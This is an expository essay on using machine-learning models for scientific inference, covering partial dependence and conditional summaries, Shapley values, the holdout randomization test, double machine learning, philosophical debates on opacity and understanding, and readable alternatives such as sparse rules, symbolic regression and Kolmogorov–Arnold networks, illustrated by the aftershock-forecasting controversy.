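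A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response wants to learn about the cells, not one particular model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a LASSO. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking because it spreads credit back to correlated genes that the LASSO dropped. Adding a ridge penalty when fitting the model also spreads credit among correlated genes, and the marginal ranking then worked about as well. Fitting this alternative model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

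Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from learning about a phenomenon, and trace many disputes over these methods to confusion between the two goals. An auditor may reasonably ask how a model treats impossible inputs, since someone might supply them, but the answer is of little use to a scientist studying the phenomenon.

Conditional summaries aren't enough on their own, because they can't separate a feature's own contribution from that of its correlates, and they don't all treat suppressors the same way. Suppose s and n are normally distributed and a case has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. The marginal Shapley values are 2 and 0. The conditional values are 1.5 and 0.5, because learning that the noise is zero shows that the high value of x₁ is all signal. So x₂ gets credit even though its conditional curve is flat.

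*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) recommends reporting both versions when features are strongly correlated. It compares the feature rankings from the two versions using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement was 0.80 to 0.82 on insurance data but only 0.47 to 0.58 on California house prices, and strongly correlated features such as latitude and longitude changed rank the most. Disagreement between the versions is also useful. In the suppressor model, a scientist who sees a partial dependence slope of −1 beside a flat conditional curve can tell that the model uses x₂ to correct something else.

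Neither version describes what would happen if someone changed a feature in the world, because that change might affect other features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accounts for these indirect effects, but the analyst must already know which features influence which.

### How much of the model the curves keep

Any set of one-feature curves describes a model as a sum of separate feature effects, even though the features may interact. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much the curves miss by trying to rebuild the model from them. For each new case, they add up the heights of the curves at that case's feature values and compare the total with the model's prediction. They turn Shapley values into curves by averaging them over cases with similar values of the feature, and do the same with *LIME*, which fits a small linear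 regression to the model's predictions around one case.

The table shows the share of the variation in the predictions that each summary reproduced, averaged over 13 real datasets and four kinds of model. For the last column, each curve was first rescaled by the factor that gave the best fit.

| Summary | Curves as they are | Curves rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
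| Shapley values | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

Shapley values did best, but most of their lead over partial dependence disappeared after rescaling, so the partial dependence curves had roughly the right shapes but the wrong heights. ALE was not measurably better than partial dependence, even though these datasets have the correlated features ALE was designed for. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions may cancel ALE's advantage, but they did not test this.

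They also prove that if the features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary. Consistent with this, Shapley values did slightly worse in their simulations with independent features. When the features had a correlation of 0.85, the summed curves still reproduced 90.5% of the variation in a random forest's predictions, but only 54.1% of the variation in a neural network's. They suggest, also without testing it, that this is because a tree can't predict anything outside the range of outcomes in its training data, while a network can produce extreme values for inputs that never occur.

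The summed curves predicted the outcome itself almost as well as the original models did. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of cases scores 1, the original models averaged 0.917, the summed Shapley curves 0.895 and the summed partial dependence curves 0.890. Interactions evidently added little to accuracy on these datasets. A scientist with a different dataset can run the same check before relying on the plots. For the drug network, the summed curves predict 0.5 for every patient, so they reproduce none of the variation.

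## When does a summary of the model count as a finding about the world?

A plot can describe a network correctly and still mislead a scientist about the world. The network may have learned the wrong function, or the plot may show something that concerns only the network. Freiesleben and colleagues explain how a scientist can draw a conclusion about a phenomenon from a summary of a model. They accept that nobody can interpret a network's parts one at a time, so they ask what the whole function represents.

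### Models that represent only as a whole

Scientists usually build models whose parts mean something. Termine and colleagues give the example of the SIR model of epidemics, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the removed (R), who have recovered or died. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the fraction of infected people who recover or die each day. If β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, people stay infectious for ten days on average, and each infects about three others early in the epidemic. To predict the effect of a drug that halves the infectious period, an epidemiologist can double γ, which lowers the number each person infects from about three to about 1.5.

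The SIR model is elementwise representational, like the one-feature regression of mathematics grades. To achieve this, modellers choose a few variables carefully, allow only certain relations between them, and drop or reinterpret any part that has no meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this takes background knowledge, and that scientists who insist on it may end up with models too simple for the phenomenon.

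Nobody examines the weights of a network this way. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that a network represents something only as a whole, a property they call *holistic representationality*. What it represents depends on the loss function. Suppose three students have identical features and mathematics grades of 8, 10 and 15. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is their mean, 11, but the one with the smallest total absolute error is their median, 10. A perfect network trained with squared error would therefore output the *conditional mean*, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which is the average outcome among all cases with features x. A real network only approximates m, so scientists can't use it to answer a question that they couldn't answer with m itself.

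### Five steps from a question to an answer

The imaginary researcher with the student data has a network that predicts mathematics grades from all the available features. Its mean squared error on new students is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, which used only one feature. She wants to know how language skills relate to mathematics skills. To make the question precise, she asks for the average mathematics grade of students with a given Portuguese grade, written E[Y | Xₚ], where Xₚ is the Portuguese grade.

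She then checks whether the question is *identifiable*, which means that a perfect network could answer it, perhaps with some extra information. The network uses many features and the question mentions only one, so she has to average over the rest:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ]

Suppose that among students with a grade of 12 in Portuguese, 60% miss few classes and average 12 in mathematics, while 40% miss many and average 9. Their overall average in mathematics is then 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8. A perfect network would supply the two mathematics averages, 12 and 9, but the percentages have to come from data about the students.

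The third step is to find a *property descriptor*, a rule that computes an answer from any model and gives the right answer for the perfect model. Here the rule averages the network's predictions over the students at each Portuguese grade, which produces the conditional curve. Freiesleben and colleagues also require the rule to be continuous, so that a network close to m gives an answer close to the right one.

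Few students have any particular Portuguese grade, so to estimate the curve she makes six extra copies of the data, each with every Portuguese grade shifted up or down by 1, 2 or 3 points. At each grade, she averages the network's predictions over all the real and altered students with that grade. She justifies the shifts by arguing that students' performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently, so someone who got 11 could easily have got 12. The resulting curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between 8 and 17.

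Each extra copy shifts a student's grade but keeps the student's other attributes, so the average at 12 now includes the attributes of students who really got 9 or 15. Much larger shifts would bring the conditional curve close to an ordinary partial dependence curve, which averages over all students. How far to shift the grades depends on how noisy they are, and the researcher has to know something about schools to judge that.

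The last step is to quantify the uncertainty, which has two sources. *Estimation error* comes from averaging over a limited number of students, and *model error* comes from the difference between the network and m. The researcher can see how much the curve moves by resampling the data and retraining. The 95% confidence intervals are narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there are few students. Most of the width comes from model error. Based on these calculations, she can be confident about the middle of the range, but the true averages for weaker and stronger students could be far from the curve.

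These intervals depend on the assumption that the learning algorithm is *unbiased*, meaning that the average of the networks it would learn from many independent samples equals m. Freiesleben and colleagues call this assumption strong and "unfortunately not testable". Suppose the true curve bends sharply at one grade, and the algorithm always smooths out the bend. Every retrained network would make the same mistake, and the interval there could be narrow and wrong. Such bias is realistic, because common techniques for improving predictions, such as stopping the training early, reduce variation by allowing some bias. Freiesleben and colleagues add that resampling may also understate the variation.

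The researcher doesn't need a network for this question, because every student in the file has a mathematics grade and she could average the recorded grades directly. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend flexible models for inference when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is hard to measure or lies in the future. They advise against them when scientists can calculate the answer more reliably in another way. If she had the attributes of 10,000 students but mathematics grades for only 395, the network could help estimate the missing grades. With the data she has, the averages would be a good check on the curve.

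### Why equally accurate models give different summaries

The researcher also finds that networks with similar accuracy produce different curves. Leo Breiman described this problem in 2001 as the multiplicity of good models.

A model's mean squared error on new cases has two parts: variation in the outcome that the features can't predict, and the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the conditional mean, m. Nobody knows how the network's 8.9 divides between them. If the unpredictable part is 8, the remaining 0.9 means that the network's predictions are typically about 0.95 grade points from m. A second network with the same error could be equally far off in the opposite direction, so the two could typically differ by as much as 1.9 points. If the unpredictable part is only 5, they could differ by almost 4. A high error may come mostly from unpredictable variation,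 but it still leaves room for larger differences between the predictions of models that look equally accurate.

How much this affects a summary depends on which cases the summary uses. Let y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise with variance 1, where the features are normally distributed with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The models f = x₁ + x₂ and g = 2x₁ have mean squared errors of 1.00 and 1.02, a difference that a few hundred test cases would probably not reveal. But the partial dependence on x₂ has a slope of 1 for f and 0 for g, while the conditional curves for x₂ have slopes of 1.99 for f and 1.98 for g.

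The conditional curves agree because they average predictions only over realistic cases, where the two models give nearly the same predictions. Averaging can't increase the typical error, so a conditional curve is at least as close to the truth, on average, as the model behind it. An ordinary partial dependence curve has no such guarantee, because it can also average over cases that never occur, and a low test error is almost no evidence of accuracy there. This is a good reason to prefer conditional summaries for questions about association, but a slope of 1.98 then describes x₂ together with everything that varies with it.

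Any disagreement that remains between conditional curves is uncertainty about the world. Retraining the same kind of network captures only some of that uncertainty, because a random forest might be just as accurate and give a curve outside the intervals from retraining. Trying several kinds of model is a further test that takes little effort, though they could all share a mistake.

### Other questions and the methods that fit them

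Scientists need methods other than the conditional curve to find out whether a feature matters, how much it matters, or what would happen if they changed it.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs besides a good predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional curve | The average outcome at each value of one feature | Data on which values of the other features go with it |
| Holdout randomization test | A p-value for the hypothesis that a feature adds no information to the others | The distribution of that feature given the others |
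| Refitting without a feature | The rise in the lowest achievable error when nobody knows the feature | A second model, trained equally well |
| Double machine learning | The average effect of a treatment | A model of who gets the treatment, and no unmeasured common causes |

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, have in mind laboratories that measure thousands of genes to find those associated with sensitivity to a drug. Researchers often fit a predictive model, rank the genes by some importance score and report the top ones as discoveries, with no control over how many are false. The proposed test works as follows:

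1. Fit any model to the training data, and measure its loss on held-out cases.
2. In the held-out cases, replace the feature with random values that are plausible given each case's other features, and measure the loss again.
3. Repeat the second step K times, and count how often the loss is as low as the original one or lower.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by K + 1 to get the p-value.

If the feature adds nothing to the others, its real values predict no better than random replacements. If five of 999 replacements predict as well as the real values, the p-value is 6/1,000 = 0.006.

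A biased or poor model won't raise the test's rate of false discoveries, though a poor one will miss features that matter. The test also requires fitting the model only once. Earlier tests of this kind refitted it after every replacement, which for 1,000 genes and 999 replacements would mean almost a million fits.

As with restricted shuffling, the hard part is estimating how each feature depends on the others, and a bad estimate can produce false discoveries. Tansey and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating the distribution several times on resampled data and weighting the comparisons pessimistically. They can't eliminate it, and they cite a proof by Shah and Peters that testing this kind of independence is essentially impossible without some assumption about the data.

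A small p-value doesn't mean that a feature is useful, since a large enough sample can reveal a tiny contribution. The size of the contribution is the conditional importance described earlier, which a scientist can estimate by refitting the model without the feature. Under squared error, it equals

E[(Y − m₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))²] − E[(Y − m(X))²]

where m₋ⱼ is the conditional mean given every feature except j. Two networks can differ by chance even when they use the same features, so a small difference is meaningful only if it persists over several training runs.

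Both methods measure what a feature adds to the others, so both will detect a suppressor variable. In the earlier example, leaving out x₂, the pure noise, and refitting raises the error by 0.5. If the signal and noise are normally distributed, replacing x₂ with plausible values raises the error by 1. (For a perfect model under squared error, the second figure is always twice the first, because the real value and its replacement contribute equal variation.) The test would therefore correctly report x₂ as a discovery, even though x₂ has no association with the outcome on its own.

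### What it takes to reach a cause

Even a perfect conditional mean describes only associations. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a predictive model can still reveal a feature's causal effect under some conditions. One is the *backdoor criterion*, which roughly requires that the other features account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome, and that none of the other features is an effect of it.

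In the earlier flu example, suppose that vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same age group are otherwise alike. If everyone were vaccinated, 7% of the population would catch flu, and if nobody were, 12% would. Ordinary partial dependence compares these two rates, so its slope is the causal effect of vaccination. Someone who read the rising conditional curve as causal would conclude that vaccination causes flu. The partial dependence curve is therefore the right choice here, although it is the wrong one for the researcher's question about grades.

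A scientist could read this effect off a flexible model's partial dependence curve, but any bias in the model would pass straight into the answer. Bonvini and colleagues describe an alternative, now often called *double machine learning*, which uses two kinds of model. One predicts the outcome for a person with features x, with the treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x). The other predicts the probability π(x) that such a person gets the treatment. For each person the computer calculates

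μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + [(A − π(x)) / (π(x)(1 − π(x)))] × (Y − μ_A(x))

where A is 1 for people who had the treatment and 0 for everyone else, and then averages the results.

Suppose a quarter of students like Ana have tutoring in Portuguese, and the outcome model predicts that they get 12 in mathematics with tutoring and 11 without. The predicted effect is 1 point. Ana has tutoring and gets 13, so the prediction for her is 1 point too low. The correction multiplies this error by four, because only one in four such students has tutoring, and adds it to the predicted effect, which gives 1 + 4 × (13 − 12) = 5. This result means little for a single student, but over many students the corrections cancel most of the outcome model's bias.

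The remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors. With 10,000 people, errors of about 0.1 in each model would contribute only about 0.01, which is about the size of ordinary sampling error. Researchers can therefore use flexible models that need a lot of data to become accurate and still get a precise estimate, as long as they train the models on different people from the ones they average over. Bonvini and colleagues add that the settings that give the best predictions aren't always the best for estimating the effect, which complicates Breiman's advice to choose methods by their accuracy on new data.

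The estimate is causal only if there is no unmeasured confounding. If motivated students seek out tutoring and no feature records motivation, double machine learning will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Students of every kind must also have some chance of getting tutoring and some chance of not getting it, because otherwise there is nobody to compare them with.

### Is opacity what limits understanding?

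Someone can know that tutoring raises grades without understanding why. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to scientists understanding a phenomenon with a deep network is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network's opacity.

Sullivan begins with a simple model from the 1970s, in which the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a neighbourhood as a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin moves merely because it is in the minority. This shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. Whether the model explains segregation in real cities depends on why people actually move, and researchers gathered evidence about that only years later. It doesn't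 depend on whether someone runs the model on a board or in a particular programming language.

Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the link is strong. Another, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 medical problems. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that the frequency of diabetes tests was of little use for prediction because doctors order them at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this to suggest that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions rather than disease, which weakens the link.

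The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it identified which of two people was gay with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women. Its developers presented this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But many of the features it used, such as grooming, are cultural and have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan concludes that the link must explain why the three networks offer such different degrees of understanding, since they are equally opaque.

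The comparison shows that the link matters, but it can't rule out that opacity matters too, because opacity doesn't vary across the cases. Testing that would require comparing an opaque model with a transparent one whose link is equally good. The third case even suggests that opacity matters, since the problem with the hormone theory became clear partly because people found out what the network was responding to. If scientists can't tell which patterns a network uses, they don't know which links to test.

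Critics also reject Sullivan's comparison of neural networks with more familiar black boxes. A climate scientist can rely on a program that computes factorials without knowing how it works, but the scientist knows what a factorial is. Nobody has a comparable description of the function a network computes. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and there is no short rule for determining which of them a digit-recognition network will classify as a 7.

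Sullivan thinks a general idea of how the network works is enough, and that scientists can get one from how it was trained and from *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Such a map can show that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But each map describes the network's behaviour only for one image and slight variations of it, and some widely used methods produce similar maps even after researchers randomise the network's weights.

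In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart attributes much of the disagreement to different senses of "understanding". Suppose a network correctly forecasts a storm. To understand why the storm occurs, a forecaster needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. The forecaster must also accept it on good grounds and be able to reason with it, for example to work out what would happen if the sea were warmer. The network's weights might contain such an explanation, but scientists typically don't know whether they do, so they can't accept it or reason with it. Beisbart's example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading physical model, although their makers used almost no meteorology to build them.

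Beisbart accepts that scientists can use information extracted from a network to help explain something. The conditional curve for the student grades is an example. It doesn't explain why the two grades rise together, but it shows educational researchers the range over which there is something to explain. On this view, Sullivan is right about what scientists can do with an opaque model after further research, but would be wrong to claim that a correct prediction already provides an explanation.

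### Theory as an aid to interpretation

Termine and colleagues argue that further research of this kind has to draw on *domain theory*, the established knowledge of the scientific field. The makers of the SIR model needed such knowledge from the start. For instance, they left out any return from infected to susceptible because they assumed that people who catch the disease become immune. But engineers can choose a network's architecture and fit its weights while knowing little about the field. The parts of the model then don't match the concepts that scientists in the field use, which Termine and colleagues call a "structural semantic gap". Scientists then need theory to help them interpret the finished model, a role for theory that Termine and colleagues call *theory-aid*.

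One example is a classifier that Capriotti and Altman published in 2011. It uses 51 input values to predict whether a change to one amino acid in a protein causes cancer. Besides measuring its accuracy, they compared the mutations with the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Terms such as "growth" and "kinase activity" scored high for cancer-causing mutations, which made sense to biologists because experiments had already tied those processes to cancer.

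Termine and colleagues point out that such a comparison doesn't show the model to be reliable. It also favours what biologists already believe, so a model that found a new mechanism might look worse than one that rediscovered an old one. The comparison reveals something about the model only if the scores reflect the model's classifications rather than the labels in the data.

Agreement between a model and a theory can hide what the model has learned. The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises this distinction and applies it to a network that estimated the matter density of simulated universes to within about 10% from a single galaxy. Networks trained on one family of simulations failed on another. They may have learned a quirk of the simulations instead of a fact about galaxies,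 but their opacity makes this hard to establish. The second family of simulations exposed a weak link, as Sullivan would expect. To repair it, cosmologists would probably need to find out what the networks had learned.

### Findings that don't require an explanation

Many scientific findings are not explanations, and opacity may do little harm to these. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* argues this using the example of cancer research. A biologist who wants to know the mechanism of a cancer has to match parts of the model to genes and processes, and the relations between those parts to the ways genes and processes interact. According to the paper, this is impossible for large machine learning models. A biologist who wants to sort tumours into molecular types can instead compare the model's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. The paper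 also warns that if a field's best models are good at classification but useless for finding mechanisms, its researchers may start to value classification more.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a search for asteroid trails in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 trails, and an automated system trained on their classifications then proposed 2,487 new ones. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of these without needing to know how the system worked, because an expert can recognise a trail in an image. The checking was essential because almost a third of the proposals remained unconfirmed.

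Checking is harder when nobody knows the right answer. The paper proposes four conditions for trusting an opaque method in astronomy. The training data should cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities, and researchers should keep track of any bias their own choices introduce. They should test the method where other methods have already established the answer. Where no answer has been established, they should trust the method's results only if independent methods agree.

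Independence can be hard to achieve. PRIMO, a method that learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, produced a sharper version of the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. No simulation of this type has satisfied all 11 constraints that astronomers derived from observations of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. If two methods learned from these simulations and produced the same image of that black hole, they might agree because they share the simulations' errors. Agreement with the older imaging algorithms would be better evidence, because those assume only general properties of an image, such as smoothness.

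## Can a model be accurate and still readable?

Scientists need many of these checks only because they can't read the model. If an accurate model were also readable, they could compare its parts directly with what they know about the phenomenon. They can try to get such a model by restricting its form before fitting it, by replacing a fitted network with a short formula, or by translating the network's hidden units into quantities that people recognise.

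### The case against explaining opaque models

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a decision affects someone's liberty or health, people should use a model that is readable from the start, not an opaque one with a separate explanation. An explanation that matched the opaque model exactly could replace it. If the explanation agrees with the model only 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are.

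An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both features are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a rule based on race might reproduce most of the predictions. A judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Conditional Shapley values carry the same risk, because they can give credit to a feature the model ignores.

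This argument is strongest against explanations that substitute for the whole model. A scientist who only wants to know how the average prediction varies with age doesn't need a copy of the model, and can estimate the error in the answer. Rudin suggests that many so-called explanations are "summaries of predictions", which fairly describes the plots and scores that scientists use.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

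Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that the most accurate models are generally complicated ones. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off, at least for data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned a much shorter model from data on Broward County, Florida:

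- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two models have similar error rates, but COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it without a standard machine learning algorithm, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be readable if published. Matching its error rate is therefore weak evidence about what a large network could achieve. Rudin's stronger evidence is that readable and standard machine learning methods predict re-arrest about equally well, whatever the type of crime.

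Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, with data that included repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that a benchmark on a fixed dataset does not measure.

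A simple model may be as accurate as a complex one when the outcome is noisy, because many different functions then predict it about equally well. When the features almost completely determine the outcome, far fewer functions come close to the best accuracy. Rudin and Carlson (2019) say in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that nearly all methods perform similarly in many fields, but that deep networks lead in computer vision.

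### Adding a few surfaces to the curves

An additive model stays easy to graph if it includes only a few interactions. The modeller fits a curve for each feature, ranks pairs of features by how much each pair would reduce the remaining error, and adds a surface for each of the best pairs. The resulting model can't represent an interaction among three features, such as the product x₁x₂x₃.

Interactions seem to matter little in many real tabular datasets. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiment, sums of one curve per feature predicted outcomes almost as well as the original models. Those curves summarised models that were already fitted, so an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes might do better, and adding surfaces for a few pairs of features might recover some of the remaining lost accuracy. A bank with a million applicants might still value the last small gain in accuracy highly, but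 a scientist who wants to know how risk changes with age would probably accept the loss.

### When hand-picked transforms are enough

Scientists can also keep linear regression and transform the features. For example, they often use the logarithm of income to predict life satisfaction because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale. They can also multiply two features to allow for an interaction. The drug network's output equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ on its four points, so a linear regression with x₁x₂ as an added feature would fit it perfectly.

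Allen and Tkatchenko (2022), in *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences*, ask when flexible models improve on regressions of this kind. One of their examples predicts adult height from nine facts about a person's childhood, such as the parents' heights and income (one passage of the paper says body mass index instead). With data from 6,283 people, a linear regression explained 77% of the variance and a neural network 78%. The network learned a curve that departed from the straight line mainly for unusually short or tall children, who were too few to affect the overall accuracy.

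In another example, a linear model and a network predict how well short strands of RNA silence a gene. Each of the 84 yes-or-no features records whether a particular base occupies a particular position. A feature with only two values can't have a curved effect, so the network could be more accurate than the linear model only by learning interactions between features. There are 3,486 possible pairs of features but only 2,431 strands, too few to learn many interactions. Allen and Tkatchenko found that the network's partial dependence was almost identical to the linear model's, and they call the two models' performance comparable.

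Their printed scores fit this conclusion less well. The network explained 53% of the variance in the test data, and the linear model explained 42% or 45% (the sentence reporting the scores is ambiguous). If 53% isn't a misprint, the network may have learned useful interactions that cancel out in the partial dependence curves.

A third example is predicting a crystal's formation energy, which measures its stability, from only the proportions of its elements. Aluminium oxide (Al₂O₃), for instance, is 0.4 aluminium and 0.6 oxygen. As the dataset grew, a network with six hidden layers became clearly more accurate than the linear model. Individual curves for oxygen had different slopes in different materials, and the pattern differed between materials containing silicon and those containing chlorine. A linear model would need an unmanageable number of hand-picked products of features to capture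 these differences.

Allen and Tkatchenko suggest questions that a scientist can ask before fitting anything:

- Are there reasons to expect curves or interactions with these features?
- Do most of the features have only a few possible values?
- Do the features with curved effects matter much for the outcome, and do many cases fall where the curves bend?
- How large is the dataset compared with the number of features?

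For the student grades, the answers favour a linear model. Many of the features have only a few possible values, and there are more possible pairs of features than students. A linear regression on all the features might therefore come close to the network's error of 8.9. But the questions are an unproven checklist, and scientists often use a flexible model to answer the first one. Fitting both models and comparing them on new cases is more reliable. If the network predicts better, scientists can look for transforms in its plots to add to the regression.

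### The aftershock network

A large earthquake sets off aftershocks, whose locations are harder to forecast than their timing. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) trained a network to forecast these locations. They divided the area around each of 199 large earthquakes into cells, and trained the network on about 131,000 of these cells to predict whether a cell would have at least one aftershock.

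The features described how the earthquake had changed the stress in each cell. The network received the absolute values of the six independent stress components, along with the negatives of those values, which add no information. It had six hidden layers of 50 units, with 650 parameters in the first layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 51 in the output layer, or 13,451 in total.

On new earthquakes, the network ranked a random cell with aftershocks above a random cell without any 84.9% of the time. The Coulomb failure stress change, the most widely used physical criterion, did so 58.3% of the time.

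Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, got the same score, to two decimal places, from a logistic regression with two parameters:

Pr(aftershocks) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)))

Here x is the sum of the absolute stress components. The two models also made false alarms at the same rate. Only 5.4% of the cells to which either model gave a probability above one half had aftershocks.

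The alternative is simpler than the comparison of two parameters with 13,451 suggests. The ranking score depends only on the order of the cells, and a logistic curve with a single feature doesn't change that order, so the raw sum of stress components would score 0.85 without any fitting. Mignan and Broccardo point out that in 2017 DeVries, Meade and others had already found about the same score for this sum and for two other measures of stress.

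Mignan and Broccardo then replaced stress with two quantities that seismologists can measure more directly. These are a cell's distance r from the rupture and the average slip d of the fault, both in metres. This model has three parameters and scores 0.86:

log-odds = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

A cell ten times as far away has about a tenth of the odds of an aftershock. The coefficient on distance is twice the size of the coefficient on slip, so doubling the distance has the same effect as dividing the slip by four. Seismologists couldn't have found these relationships by looking at the network's weights. They can compare them with the established law that aftershock density falls as a power of distance.

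The equation's probabilities are much too high to use as forecasts, as the 5.4% figure shows, although comparisons between cells still hold. For example, it gives a 71% probability of aftershocks in a cell 10 km from a fault that slipped by 1 metre. The probabilities are too high because Mignan and Broccardo trained the equation on equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, and cells with aftershocks are far rarer in reality.

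*Nature* published a version of the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. In a reply (2019), Brendan Meade, one of the network's makers, dismissed it as nothing new. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), Meade answered that a simpler model's close match to the network was a core result of the original paper. That paper did find that a few measures of stress explained most of the network's predictions. But the team had already ranked these measures before training the network, so it seems to have added little, although using a network to discover a simple pattern is a reasonable strategy.

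Other criticisms are weaker. Mignan told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", but an overfitted network should do worse on new earthquakes, and this one did as well as the two-parameter model. The data scientist Rajiv Shah complained of data leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the training data. But leakage is unlikely to explain the network's score, because the two-parameter model achieved the same score and can hardly memorise test cases.

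Mignan argues in *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019) that the researchers chose a method that did not suit their data. A network that recognises handwritten digits takes at least 784 pixels as features and may need only two hidden layers, whereas the aftershock network had 12 features and six hidden layers. The researchers also entered each cell as a separate row of a table, which discarded the spatial pattern that a deep network might have used.

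One of the two simple models suggests that stress determines where aftershocks happen, while the other uses only distance and slip. Because changes in stress shrink with distance, either model could be a proxy for the other. Both equations are easy to read, but we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

### Searching for a formula

Mignan and Broccardo chose their formula using what seismologists already knew. *Symbolic regression* automates the search for a formula. The modeller supplies a set of operations, such as addition, multiplication and logarithms, and the computer looks for combinations of features and operations that fit the data. A common method starts with random formulas, keeps the best, and changes or recombines parts of them over many rounds. A penalty on length favours short formulas.

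Allen and Tkatchenko describe a formula from an automated search that predicts whether a compound ABX₃ will form a crystal structure called perovskite:

τ = r_X/r_B − n_A(n_A − (r_A/r_B) / ln(r_A/r_B))

The r terms are the radii of the three ions, and n_A is the oxidation state of A. The formula is correct for 92% of 576 compounds. It isn't a weighted sum, so a reader needs a little calculus to tell whether τ rises or falls with r_A. When A is larger than B, τ falls as r_A grows, until r_A is about 2.72 times r_B, and then rises. A scientist can derive this once for every possible compound, without running the model on any of them.

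The search becomes much harder with more features. The number of possible formulas with exactly five additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions rises from about 31 million with three features to about 46 trillion with 32. Many of these are duplicates, such as x₁ + x₂ and x₂ + x₁. Allen and Tkatchenko also note that the computation limits where the method is practical.

Several short formulas may also fit equally well. For x between 0 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 never differ by more than 0.01, so a scientist with slightly noisy data couldn't tell them apart. At x = 6, the first is about −0.3 and the second is −30. The scientist would need evidence from outside the original range to treat either as a law of nature. If the phenomenon has no short formula, as may be true of most social outcomes, the search will return an approximation that is easy to mistake for a law.

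### Networks built from curves

*Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, introduced in 2024, are a compromise between a formula and an ordinary neural network. Each connection has an adjustable curve instead of a weight, and each unit only adds its inputs. After training, a scientist can plot every curve and try to replace it with a familiar function, such as a sine or a square.

The name comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several features, over a bounded range, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. Multiplication is a simple example:

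x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A network with two hidden units can multiply two features using four straight lines in the first layer and two parabolas in the second. All six graphs are easy to draw, but a reader has to do some algebra to see that together they compute the product.

Quite different curves can also represent the same function. If both features are positive, their product is exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂), which takes a single hidden unit, two logarithms and an exponential. Two scientists could therefore fit the same function perfectly and draw different conclusions from the curves, just as they could from the weights of an ordinary network. The theorem doesn't guarantee readable curves either, because some functions require extremely jagged ones.

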